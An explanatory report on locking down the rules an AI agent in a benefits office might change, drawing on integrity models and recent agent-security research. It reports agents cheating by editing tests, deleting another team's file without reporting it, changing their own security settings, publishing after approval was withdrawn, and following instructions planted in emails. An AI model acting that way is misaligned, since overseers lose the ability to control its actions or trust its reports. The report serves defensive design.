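The parameter table keeps the income limit out of the model's text, but the limit is safe there only if the agent cannot write to the table. The office could ensure this by giving the agent a database account that can read the table but not change it. If the agent then tries to change the limit, the database returns an error. An instruction never to change the table would not make the limit read-only on its own, because the agent would still be able to change it.

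### Instructions and trained rules

Developers train some rules into their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the companies' models should behave, both contain a few rules that a model should follow whatever a user asks. These rules concern extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons. Users can't delete a trained rule the way they could delete one in a prompt, but both kinds work by making some outputs much less likely. No developer has trained a model on one benefits office's income limit, so the office would be relying on the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

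That habit weakens when someone works against it. Developers also train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, and some harnesses scan incoming text for them. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that both methods make attacks succeed less often but don't guarantee protection. Legitimate documents contain instructions too, and attackers get past most published defences by adapting their text to each one.

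### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) compared instructions with locked files, using models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers started with two public sets of programming tasks. Each task has a description of what a program should do and some tests, which are small programs that check its answers. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description. If the right answer was 4, the altered test might require 5. In another version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so a program could pass both only by cheating. They told the models to follow the description and gave them up to ten attempts, with feedback on each failure. A model that followed the description would fail every task, so the share of tasks a model passed was its cheating rate.

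All four versions of the instructions told the models not to modify the tests. The loosest version also asked them to pass all the tests. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was faulty, rather than adapt the program to pass it. On the simpler set of tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of tasks under the strictest version. On the harder set, which uses real software projects with many files, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. An office that tested an instruction on easy cases could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

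When the researchers made the test files read-only, the models could no longer pass by editing them, and they still did well on the original, unaltered tasks. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but made the models worse at the original tasks. A benefits office that hid its rules from the agent would have a similar problem, because the agent could no longer answer claimants' questions.

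An office that makes a rule read-only also has to protect the facts the rule applies to. Suppose the 14-day deadline is read-only and a supervisor tells the agent to reduce the number of late files. If the agent can edit the date on which a document arrived, it can make late files look on time without changing the deadline.

The researchers also let a model that found an error in a task submit a set phrase calling for a person, which ended the run. On the harder tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. An office can easily do something similar by giving the agent a way to report that it cannot finish a task within the rules, but someone has to read the reports.

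### Cheating rates in December 2026

The best current models rarely cheat in tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its scores is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

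| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models may mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, and Faisal reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%, the lowest of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

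Even the lowest cheating rate is too high for a rule that must never change. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that had 50 chances a day and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat about twice in a working week. Few of those shortcuts would involve changing a rule, though nobody has measured how many.

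Stricter instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models under three prompts, and the strictest cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Asking the agent afterwards whether it obeyed is no substitute for a lock either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

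Agents also disobey instructions in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, but in 28 reports the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. A more obedient model would not have helped in those cases. People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so they are evidence of how instructions fail but not of how often.

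### The enforcement point

An enforcement point is outside the model, so it works even if the model has lost the instruction or followed a planted one. Hu and colleagues borrow the term "reference monitor" from operating systems for a small, trusted part of the harness that the model cannot bypass. It must meet three requirements.

Every change to a read-only rule must pass through the check that protects it. Many harnesses check the agent's own tools for reading and editing files but also let the agent run general commands, which those checks do not cover. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports. Some harnesses search each command for forbidden words, but many different commands can delete a file, and one harmless-looking command can start a program that does almost anything. In the benefits office, a check in the form that the agent uses to edit records would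 miss a script that writes directly to the database. The office should put the check in the database so that it covers both routes.

The agent must also be unable to change the enforcement point, which includes the software that makes the check, the settings it reads and the accounts that can change either. If the agent's database account could grant permissions, the agent could give itself permission to change the income limit.

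The enforcement point must also be small enough for someone to check. The word filter in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and even a careful reader could not be sure that it covered every dangerous command. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong, Liao and colleagues built, has about 2,700 lines of code inside the operating system. That code does not need to recognise commands, because it looks at which file a command tries to open. The benefits office would rely on its database's own permission system, which is much larger. But thousands of organisations use the same system, and the office's part is a short list of what the agent's account may do.

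An enforcement point that relies on another model's judgment loses much of this benefit. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, in which a second agent reviews requests for approval and can let some through, so that users are interrupted less often. The second agent may catch many bad requests, but it is also a model reading text, so an office shouldn't use it to guard a statutory figure.

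Strict controls can also backfire. Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe users who turned off sandboxes, closed areas that keep an agent from reaching the rest of the computer, because the sandboxes blocked legitimate work so often. One user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The lock on the income limit should rarely get in the way of legitimate work, because no ordinary task requires the agent to change the limit.

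### Biba's rule and an agent that reads emails

A lock on the income limit does not protect the texts that the agent may write. If a planted instruction in an email can steer the agent, it can steer everything the agent writes afterwards. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the US research organisation MITRE, published a rule for this kind of problem in 1977. It gives every item an integrity level, a number for how far the organisation trusts it. A subject is a person or program that acts, and an object is what it reads or writes. If I(s) is the level of the subject and I(o) the level of the object, then:

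**s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o)**

A program can therefore pass text down to less trusted places but cannot alter anything more trusted than itself. Reading is the other half of the problem, because a trusted program may pick up bad information from an untrusted file and copy it somewhere important. In the version that Hu and colleagues apply to agents, which computer scientists call the low-water-mark policy, the subject's level falls when it reads less trusted material:

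**after s reads o, the new I(s) is the smaller of I(s) and I(o)**

The benefits office could use three levels.

| Level | Items in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| 3 | Income limit, adopted policies, the agent's permission settings |
| 2 | Staff instructions, suggested order of questions for phone calls, the agent at the start of a session |
| 1 | Claimants' emails, draft letters, proposals awaiting review |

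When the agent starts work at level 2, it can rewrite the phone questions, which require level 2, but not the 14-day deadline, which requires level 3. It then opens an email from a claimant and falls to level 1. It can still draft a reply and file a proposal, but the software now blocks any edit to the phone questions. Suppose the email contained a hidden sentence telling the agent to add a question about claimants' online banking passwords. The agent might obey, but the edit would fail. The software would also block the edit if the email were harmless, so nobody has to recognise the attack.

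Proposals belong at the lowest level because the best ones, like the one about slow payslips, often come from claimants' messages. Only a person can raise a proposal to level 3. Hu and colleagues let the owner of the information raise its authority, but never let the agent do so.

The drawback is that almost everything the agent does in this office starts with a claimant's text, so it would spend most of the day at level 1. The office could run a separate session that reads only staff notes and uses them to update the phone questions. A caseworker could also approve the new questions, though this would be somewhat less convenient than letting the agent change the draft freely.

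Starting a new session does not remove false information if the agent keeps its notes. Suppose an email falsely announces that the office's address for appeals has changed, and the agent saves this in its notes. Weeks later, the agent reads the note in a new session and puts the false address in a letter. Hu and colleagues propose ClawMMU, a system that labels each piece of stored text with a trust level. A summary gets the lowest level among its sources, and anything the model writes stays at the lowest level until the owner approves it. The software checks the label when text enters the model's context, when the agent stores or retrieves it, and when the agent acts on it. If the owner reports a source as false, the software treats everything derived from it as untrusted.

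The final check applies to the values in an action, such as the account that should receive a payment. If a value came from an untrusted document, the software blocks the action unless the owner approves it. In the benefits office, the letter software could likewise reject an appeals address that came from an email.

Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt people. It would also rely on someone correctly marking which values in each tool need checking. Even with correct labels, an agent restricted to trusted sources could still pick the wrong number from them, for example by quoting the 30-day appeal period to a claimant who asked about documents.

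### Locked folders in Codex

Programmers already use controls like these. Codex, for example, separates two settings that people often confuse. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can do, such as which folders it can write to, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user first. A user can turn off all approval requests and leave the sandbox in force. The sandbox is the setting that matters for a read-only rule, because a user can approve a request to change the rule.

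By default, Codex can edit files in the folder where the user started it, but the subfolders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only if they exist, along with everything inside them. `.git` holds the project's version history, and `.codex` can hold Codex's own settings.

Users can set different permissions within a folder. In an example in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the agent can write to the project folder, can only read one subfolder of settings, and cannot open files of a type that often contains passwords. The narrower restrictions still apply inside the writable folder. The benefits office could similarly keep drafts in a writable folder, with standard wording in a read-only subfolder.

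A setting may not do what its documentation describes. In April 2026, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex for the university's users, warned that the agent could read almost anything on a computer whatever the settings, although the documentation said that users could restrict reading. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but an office should still test its own read-only settings and repeat the test after every update. Someone signs in with the agent's account, tries every available way to change the income limit, and checks that each attempt fails. This takes a few minutes.

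### Snowflake's ceiling on agents' rights

In many systems, an agent acts with the rights of the person using it. In *PegasusAI Studio*, for example, Thareja and colleagues tie each agent action to a user and limit it to that user's privileges. This protects the income limit when the user is a caseworker, who cannot change it herself. But the office's database administrator can overwrite any figure, so an agent working for her could too.

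Snowflake, a company that runs databases for other organisations, has a control for this called restricted session scopes. An administrator lists what agents may do, and the software applies the list whenever it detects an agent. The agent can then do only what both the list and the user's own rights permit. Users can restrict their own sessions further but cannot loosen the administrator's list.

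One ready-made scope lets agents read and analyse data but not change anything. Several of Snowflake's customers let agents read everything but write only to one separate database. The benefits office could do the same, with drafts and proposals in the separate database. An administrator can also block whole roles, so that an agent cannot use the powers of a security administrator even when the user has them.

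The ceiling covers only sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's. Whether it recognises another company's agent depends on how the agent identifies itself at login or on the type of account it uses. If the benefits office's administrator gave an agent her ordinary password, Snowflake might treat the agent's actions as hers. Giving the agent a separate account avoids the problem and lets the office see in its records who changed what.

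### YoloFS and its five settings

YoloFS controls an AI agent's access to files on a user's own computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues named it after "YOLO mode", users' name for letting an agent run without any approvals. Every command the agent runs has to go through YoloFS to reach a file, so a cleverly worded command gets no more access than a simple one. The user gives each file or folder one of five settings, and a folder's setting applies to everything in it unless a file or folder inside has its own.

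| Setting | Reading | Writing | Possible use in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes | Draft letters and proposals |
| Write-ask | Yes | If the user agrees | A caseworker's own finished notes |
| Read-only | Yes | No | Copies of statutes and adopted policies |
| Ask | If the user agrees | If the user agrees | Files of claimants outside the current task |
| Deny | No | No | Passwords and staff records |

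The write-ask setting is wrong for the office's policies because the user who agrees to a change may be a caseworker with no authority to make it. The office should make controlled policies read-only and keep proposals in a separate folder, so that separation of duties does not depend on who is using the system.

YoloFS also holds back every change the agent makes until the user reviews it and commits it to the real files. The agent cannot commit changes itself. The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 10 of the tasks and stopped to ask the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command, and in eight tasks it noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it accepted the changes as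 normal, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes. Two of those three involved overwritten settings files, so an agent's approval of a new setting is weak evidence that the change is safe.

The projects in that test had no more than 41 lines of code, which made the damage easy to notice. The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. YoloFS succeeded on 99% of them and Claude Code on 98%, and YoloFS requested user input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Each task was a single step, and a program answered the requests in place of a user, so the results are weak evidence of how YoloFS would perform over a long working day. YoloFS also protects only files, so an income limit stored in a database needs a lock in the database.

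### The agent's own permissions come first

The agent's own permission settings are the first thing to lock, because every other lock depends on them. If an office locked the income limit on Monday but the settings file only on Friday, the agent could unlock the limit in between. Three of the reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected describe coding agents that changed the security settings of the program they were working in.

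YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user, and its component inside the operating system rejects any that come from the agent's side. Codex makes its settings folder read-only even where the agent may write to everything around it. In its own setup, OpenAI also keeps a separate requirements file that limits users to the two sandbox modes that confine the agent. Without a limit like this, an employee annoyed by the lock could remove it for the agent.

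In the benefits office, the list of levels is already read-only. The same protection has to cover the list of tools the agent can use, since a new tool may let it bypass the database's check. It should also cover the change log, so that the agent cannot erase evidence of a change. The agent's written instructions are a harder case, because some systems let agents improve their own instructions. If those instructions are the only thing protecting a rule, an agent that can edit them can effectively change the rule.

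## How a proposed policy change is checked and applied

The AI agent cannot change the locked 14-day document deadline, but it can propose extending it to 21 days because many employers issue payslips late. Software checks the proposal, a named person approves or rejects it, and a separate program makes any approved change.

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at Google Cloud for agents that process business documents such as invoices. An expert explains in ordinary language what the agent got wrong, and a model helps turn the explanation into a rule. Software checks the rule's format and its effect on other cases before the expert approves it. An expert can approve rules that correct the agent's output, but several administrators must approve permanent changes to the agent's core rules.

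### The marked-up change

The agent works from a read-only copy of the policy. Its proposal includes the copy's version number, here 7, so that if another change takes effect while the proposal is waiting, software can detect that the proposal is based on an old version.

| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | Document deadline, version 7 |
| Present text | Claimants have 14 days to send documents |
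| Proposed text | Claimants have 21 days to send documents |
| Applies to | Claims made on or after 1 March 2027 |
| Reason | In six months, 180 claimants wrote that an employer had not yet issued a payslip |
| Evidence | Links to the 180 claimants' messages |

The proposal shows only the words that would change. If the agent rewrote the whole page, the approver would have to search it for other alterations, which models do make when they reproduce a document. The proposal links to claimants' messages because the reason it gives is only the agent's account of them. The approver can open a few and see whether they are about payslips.

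An office can also limit the kinds of edit that a proposal may contain. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails, which are rules that allow or refuse an agent's actions. For example, a rule might stop an agent from sending confidential data outside the company. A language model proposes changes to the rules, but it can only add, delete or rewrite a rule, split one into narrower rules, or merge two into one. Each rule has a condition and a decision, and the condition can use only fields and values from a fixed list. The benefits office's proposal would be a rewrite that changes one number. Because each edit has a type, the office could send deletions to the director and rewrites to the head of policy.

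### Checks for errors and conflicts

The simplest checks confirm that the new value is a whole number of days, that the start date is in the future, and that the proposal stays within the law. If a regulation requires the office to decide every claim within 45 days, a proposed deadline of 21 days leaves 24 days for the decision, so the proposal passes.

The proposal fails the next check because a program closes any file that has been without documents for 20 days. This caused no trouble while the deadline was 14 days. Under the proposal, a claimant who sent her documents on day 21 would be on time, but her file would already be closed.

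In VEPA, two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible case meets the conditions of both. Every field has a limited set of values, so software can find such a case by comparing the conditions, before one occurs. It then returns the conflicting rules and the example case to the model, which tries again. In the benefits office, the agent adds a second edit that moves the closing date from day 20 to day 27. The two edits now form one proposal because the longer deadline would not work without the later closing date.

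Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three public sets of safe and unsafe agent actions. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with lower scores for allowing unsafe actions or refusing harmless ones. On a mixture of all three sets, VEPA scored about 0.86 by the end, against 0.80 for the better of two methods that keep their rules as ordinary text. Removing the software that rejects malformed and conflicting rules lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, more than removing any other part they tested. The guarantee doesn't cover the step before the rules apply, when a language model turns each raw action into the fixed fields. The model can misread the action, just as the benefits office's agent can misread a payslip.

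A VEPA rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough evidence supports it. The software counts the past cases in which the rule gave the right answer, s, and the wrong answer, c. It then calculates a cautious upper estimate of the rule's error rate, and activates the rule only if the estimate is below a set limit. If the calculation starts with no view about the error rate, the 95% upper estimate is the 95th percentile of this distribution:

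**Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)**

For a rule that was right in all 20 cases, the upper estimate of its error rate is about 13%, and 60 correct cases lower it to about 5%. If later feedback contradicts an active rule, the estimate rises and the rule can become inactive again.

The method works only if someone can check afterwards which decisions were right. A benefits office could use it for a rule that spots duplicate payslips, since a caseworker can confirm each duplicate. Individual cases don't show whether a 21-day deadline is right, so a person has to decide whether to change it.

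### When a looser rule takes something away

Extending a permission can block a request that used to be approved. Suppose the office allows each claimant one payment for heating and one for rent, and its software checks the heating allowance first. Someone proposes to let the heating allowance cover rent too. A claimant who asks for rent first would then use up her heating allowance, so the software would refuse her later request for heating. Another claimant could have her rent paid twice.

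Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study this problem for AI agents' permissions. Their software tries to prove that every sequence of actions that worked under the old permissions still works under the new ones. It pairs the state of the old allowances with the state of the new ones, and shows that any action that succeeds under the old rules also succeeds under the new rules and leads to another matching pair. The proof therefore covers sequences of any length, including untried ones.

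The researchers wrote 51 revisions of a small set of permissions, such as reordering them, raising a limit or removing one. Agenra certified all 21 revisions that kept every old sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change in an open-source app builder, which had raised its limit on free messages from five to ten.

A certified revision can still be harmful, because the certificate only checks whether the change takes something away. Two of the 21 certified revisions allowed actions that the researchers' separate safety rules forbade. In another test, an agent had to email a report once. Raising the limit to two emails kept every old sequence of actions working, but also let the agent send the report twice. An office needs one check for lost entitlements and another for newly possible violations. The perfect score on the 51 revisions is weak evidence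 about other policies, because the researchers chose the revisions and did not intend them as a representative sample.

The benefits office's proposal passes the first check because documents that arrive by day 14 also arrive by day 21. The second check covers the 45-day limit on decisions.

### A replay on 2,000 past claims

The office can now estimate what the change would have done. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, defines replay as re-evaluating recorded requests under different rules without carrying out any action. To test the deadline change, a program picks 2,000 of last year's claims at random and applies both versions of the deadline to each. The agent doesn't pick the claims or run the program, because it could choose cases that favour its proposal. All the figures below are invented.

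| When the documents arrived | Claims | With a 14-day deadline | With a 21-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day 14 | 1,540 | On time | On time |
| Days 15 to 21 | 236 | Late | On time |
| After day 21 | 84 | Late | Late |
| Never | 140 | Missing | Missing |

Caseworkers had already accepted 61 of the 236 late sets of documents because the claimant had a good reason, and refused the other 175 claims. According to the rule engine, 150 of those 175 claimants met every other condition. The longer deadline would therefore have given support to 150 more people, or 7.5% of the sample. But the office would have kept 224 files open for another week, a total of 1,568 extra days, while it waited for documents that came too late or never came.

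Such a replay works only if the records are complete. The office has to leave out any claim for which it didn't record when the documents arrived. The omitted claims may be mostly paper ones, and people who apply on paper may also take longer to gather their documents. The sample would then make the extension look less useful than it is.

The replay also assumes that people would have behaved as they did under the old rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that, for software that assigns work to AI models, a new policy can change which tasks people submit, and a replay of old tasks cannot capture all of that. In the benefits office, some of the 140 people who never sent documents may have given up on day 15 because the deadline had passed, and might have sent them if they had been given 21 days. But if 500 of the people who met the old deadline took five days longer under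 the new one, they would add 2,500 days of waiting, more than the replay found.

Running the new rule in shadow mode, which means testing it on live cases without putting it into effect, gives fresher data. The system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which controls a company's requests to language models, introduces new limits this way and blocks nothing until administrators understand the effect. For a deadline, shadow mode doesn't resolve the main uncertainty, which is how claimants would respond to the change, because their letters would still give them 14 days. To find out, the office would have to offer some claimants 21 days, and it would need a lawful reason for treating them differently from the rest.

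### Approval of one exact change

The proposal now goes to the head of policy with the results of the checks and the replay. Her name goes on the record, and she can't approve the change if she asked the agent to propose it. These rules don't ensure that approvers read proposals carefully.

The head of policy's approval must apply to the exact text she read. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Amazon for running agents, does this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. An agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a person can approve the file. The approval is the hash of what that person read, so any later edit cancels it. If someone changed 21 to 31 in the benefits office's proposal after the head of policy had approved it, the codes would no longer match.

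Products already on the market have got this wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes evidence from 17 published security notices about flaws that vendors had since fixed in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In 12 notices, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, Cursor ran parts of a command that were not shown on the screen when the user approved it. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it. In one of these, an OpenClaw user's approval of a script still held after the script's contents had changed. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro does not estimate how common such failures are.

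His remedy, commit-time authorization, is to check the approval again at the moment when the change takes effect. Five conditions must hold.

| Condition | In the benefits office | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is still live | The head of policy has not withdrawn it | She withdraws it after a call from the budget office |
| The facts behind it are still true | The deadline is still version 7, and the law still allows 21 days | A new regulation limits the deadline to 20 days |
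| Earlier steps are complete | The program that closes files can use day 27 | The program still uses day 20 |
| The change matches the approval | The new text says 21 days from 1 March | The stored proposal says 31 |
| The route is still open | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the proposal | A newer proposal has replaced it |

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose the head of policy approves the extension against version 7. An unrelated edit then creates version 8, so she approves the extension again, but soon withdraws this second approval because version 8 has introduced reminder letters. Her first approval is still live. Software that checked separately for a live approval and an up-to-date version number would find one in her first approval and the other in her second. It would then extend the deadline, although no live approval covers a change to version 8.

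If the software checks a proposed change at 9:00:00 and writes the new deadline at 9:00:01, the head of policy could withdraw her approval in between. The software therefore has to check and write in one transaction, a database operation that either happens completely or not at all. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, his checking software added less than a thousandth of a second on average to a process that took about a twentieth of a second.

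The agent is a poor substitute for this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models small tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs for each model, the approval or one of its conditions changed partway through. With no signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the software told them about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. When they could instead look up the current status with a tool, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it and acted without authority twice, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only a third of the runs and acted without authority in 22. An agent that received no signal could not see some of the changes, so the failures were not always due to carelessness.

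In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 fixed faults in a program and then published the result. In all 12 cases where approval had been withdrawn and the publishing service did not check for it, the models published anyway, with code that passed its tests. When the service did check for approval, none of the unauthorised versions got through, and the models usually published to a test site they had separate permission to use.

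The check can also be too strict. If the approval depended on the whole policy manual, correcting a spelling mistake on another page would send the deadline back to the head of policy. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared software that monitored everything with software that monitored only the facts relevant to a decision. Both caught all 15 outdated approvals in the main set of cases. In a separate stress test, the first reconsidered 74 decisions and the second reconsidered none. The researchers wrote the rules and cases themselves, so the gap in a working office could be much smaller. The office still has to list the relevant facts correctly, since the software will miss a change in any fact not on the list.

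### Applying the change and reversing it

The deadline changes only when a small program with its own database account reads the approved proposal, confirms the five conditions and writes version 8 of the deadline, along with the new closing date for files. This is the only account that can write to the office's policies, and it can't write to the income limit or any other statutory rule. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking AI-written workflows, divides the work in the same way. The model can only propose, separate software admits and applies the proposal, and a log that programs can add to but not edit records every change that took effect.

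The record of the change should include everything that EU trading firms must record about a software change, plus the reason and the results of the checks. The system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* writes this kind of record in the same transaction as the change, so the rules cannot change without a record. It also shows administrators which version is saved and which is in force. In the benefits office, version 8 might be ready on 12 February but apply only to claims made from 1 March. The agent must tell a person who applies on 20 February that she has 14 days.

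The office also needs a way to undo a policy change, which research on agents has mostly neglected. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found much more work on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it, and called rollback "the rarest capability".

Suppose decisions take too long in spring and the head of policy wants to return to 14 days. The program writes version 9, which sets 14 days for claims made from 1 June, and leaves version 8 in place for earlier claims. It would be wrong to restore the old file, because people who applied in April were promised 21 days in their letters. The reversal also needs approval, but it doesn't need a new replay if the office has recent figures from both periods. The closing date for files has to change back too, so the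 record should keep the two edits together.

### The Clark-Wilson model

Biba's rule explains why a proposal that starts from claimants' emails must not change a policy by itself, but not how an office can safely turn the proposal into policy. The Clark-Wilson model, which David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published in 1987, explains how. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than armies do, and more about whether their records are correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting that computer security organisations held that October in response to their paper.

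In the model, people can change protected data only by running a program that the organisation has certified for that data. The program must take the data from one valid state to another. For example, a bank transfer program that takes $50 from one account must add $50 to another. The model also requires separation of duties, so that no one person controls every step. Most parts of the model have a counterpart in the proposal path.

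| Part of the model | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that only certified programs may change | The adopted deadline |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has checked yet | Claimants' messages and the agent's proposal |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program that changes protected data | The program that applies approved proposals |
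| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the protected data are valid | A nightly check that each policy has one value for every date and stays within the law |
| Access triple | A user, a program and the data that the user may change with it | The head of policy, the program that applies proposals, and the office's own policies |
| Log | Enough information to reconstruct each change | The version record |

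The agent's account does not appear in any access triple for the office's policies, so the agent can submit a proposal but cannot run the program on its own authority. The model also requires a certified program to either turn every possible input into valid data or reject it. The office's program therefore has to reject a proposal for minus seven days, or one with a hidden instruction in the number field, as reliably as it accepts 21.

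Separation of duties also applies to the people who run the system. Only the person who certifies a program may change the list of users allowed to run it, and she may not run it herself. In the benefits office, the IT manager who certifies the program can't use it to approve a deadline. The head of policy can approve a deadline but can't give herself access to the income limit.

A rule like this fails if one person can act as two. A caseworker who knows a colleague's password could propose a change under her own name and approve it under his. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which builds on Clark and Wilson's model, lets stored information gain authority only if at least two independent sources support it. The sources must come through separately authenticated channels or from separate organisations. By that standard, having a second AI agent confirm the first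 one's proposal adds little if both read the same emails, because a planted message could mislead both.

The model also depends on the people who certify the programs, because a certified program can still contain a wrong formula like Robodebt's.

### Whether the policy is a good one

The checks compare the proposal only with rules that people have already written down. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that passing the checks in their own tests could not show that the policy behind them was right. If disability law requires the office to give some claimants extra time, but nobody has entered that rule, the 21-day proposal would pass, and so would a proposal for five days.

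Software also can't tell whether a problem calls for a new rule or an exception. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns an organisation's policies into checks on contracts. In one case, a check correctly flagged a contract that met its formal condition, but the reviewers decided that the finding did not matter for that contract. They recorded an exception and kept the rule unchanged, because narrowing it might have let a risky clause through in future. Similarly, if the head of policy found that 150 of the 180 complaints about payslips came from workers at one warehouse, she could refuse the proposal and tell caseworkers to accept late documents from that employer's staff.

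In the invented figures, the head of policy has to weigh 150 more people getting support against 224 files staying open for another week. Someone who receives a refusal a week later also has to wait a week longer before appealing or looking for help elsewhere. The acceptable delay for each extra person supported depends on what the office thinks it owes each group and how desperate people are while they wait.

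Fairness is harder still to judge, because it depends on who is in those groups. If the office records claimants' languages, the replay can show whether the people who miss the deadline are mostly those who need a translator. Otherwise, the head of policy sees only the totals. Even if the figures show a difference, she still has to decide whether extending the deadline for everyone is better than sending letters in more languages.

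The proposal also compares 21 days only with 14. The program can easily repeat the replay with 18 or 28 days, but it can't suggest that the office collect payslips directly from employers. The agent might, if someone asks. The office can require every proposal to include at least one alternative that doesn't change the rule. It can also have the head of policy write her own reason for the decision, so that a claimant who asks why the deadline is 21 days gets the office's answer.

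## How well human approval catches bad changes

The head of policy can refuse a harmful proposal only if she notices the harm, and a caseworker can stop a misleading letter only if he spots the mistake before sending it. The oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires also depends on people noticing problems. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from programming, where agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day and software records every answer.

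### How often people approve

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Careful reviewers may still approve most requests, because most requests are harmless. If the benefits office's agent filed 200 proposals in a month and eight were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 96% of the proposals. People also look harder at some requests than at others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole pieces of work. A policy proposal is more like a plan than a request to run one command, so it may get closer attention. But users may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they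 found a mistake.

Many users stop reviewing changes. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience. The benefits office's approval screen should not have a "don't ask again" button.

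*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest had reviews only from AI tools. Differences between projects explain part of this. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' changes got a review, compared with 65% of the people's. A person took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' changes and 47% of the reviews of people's changes. The records don't show how many mistakes reviewers found, and a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

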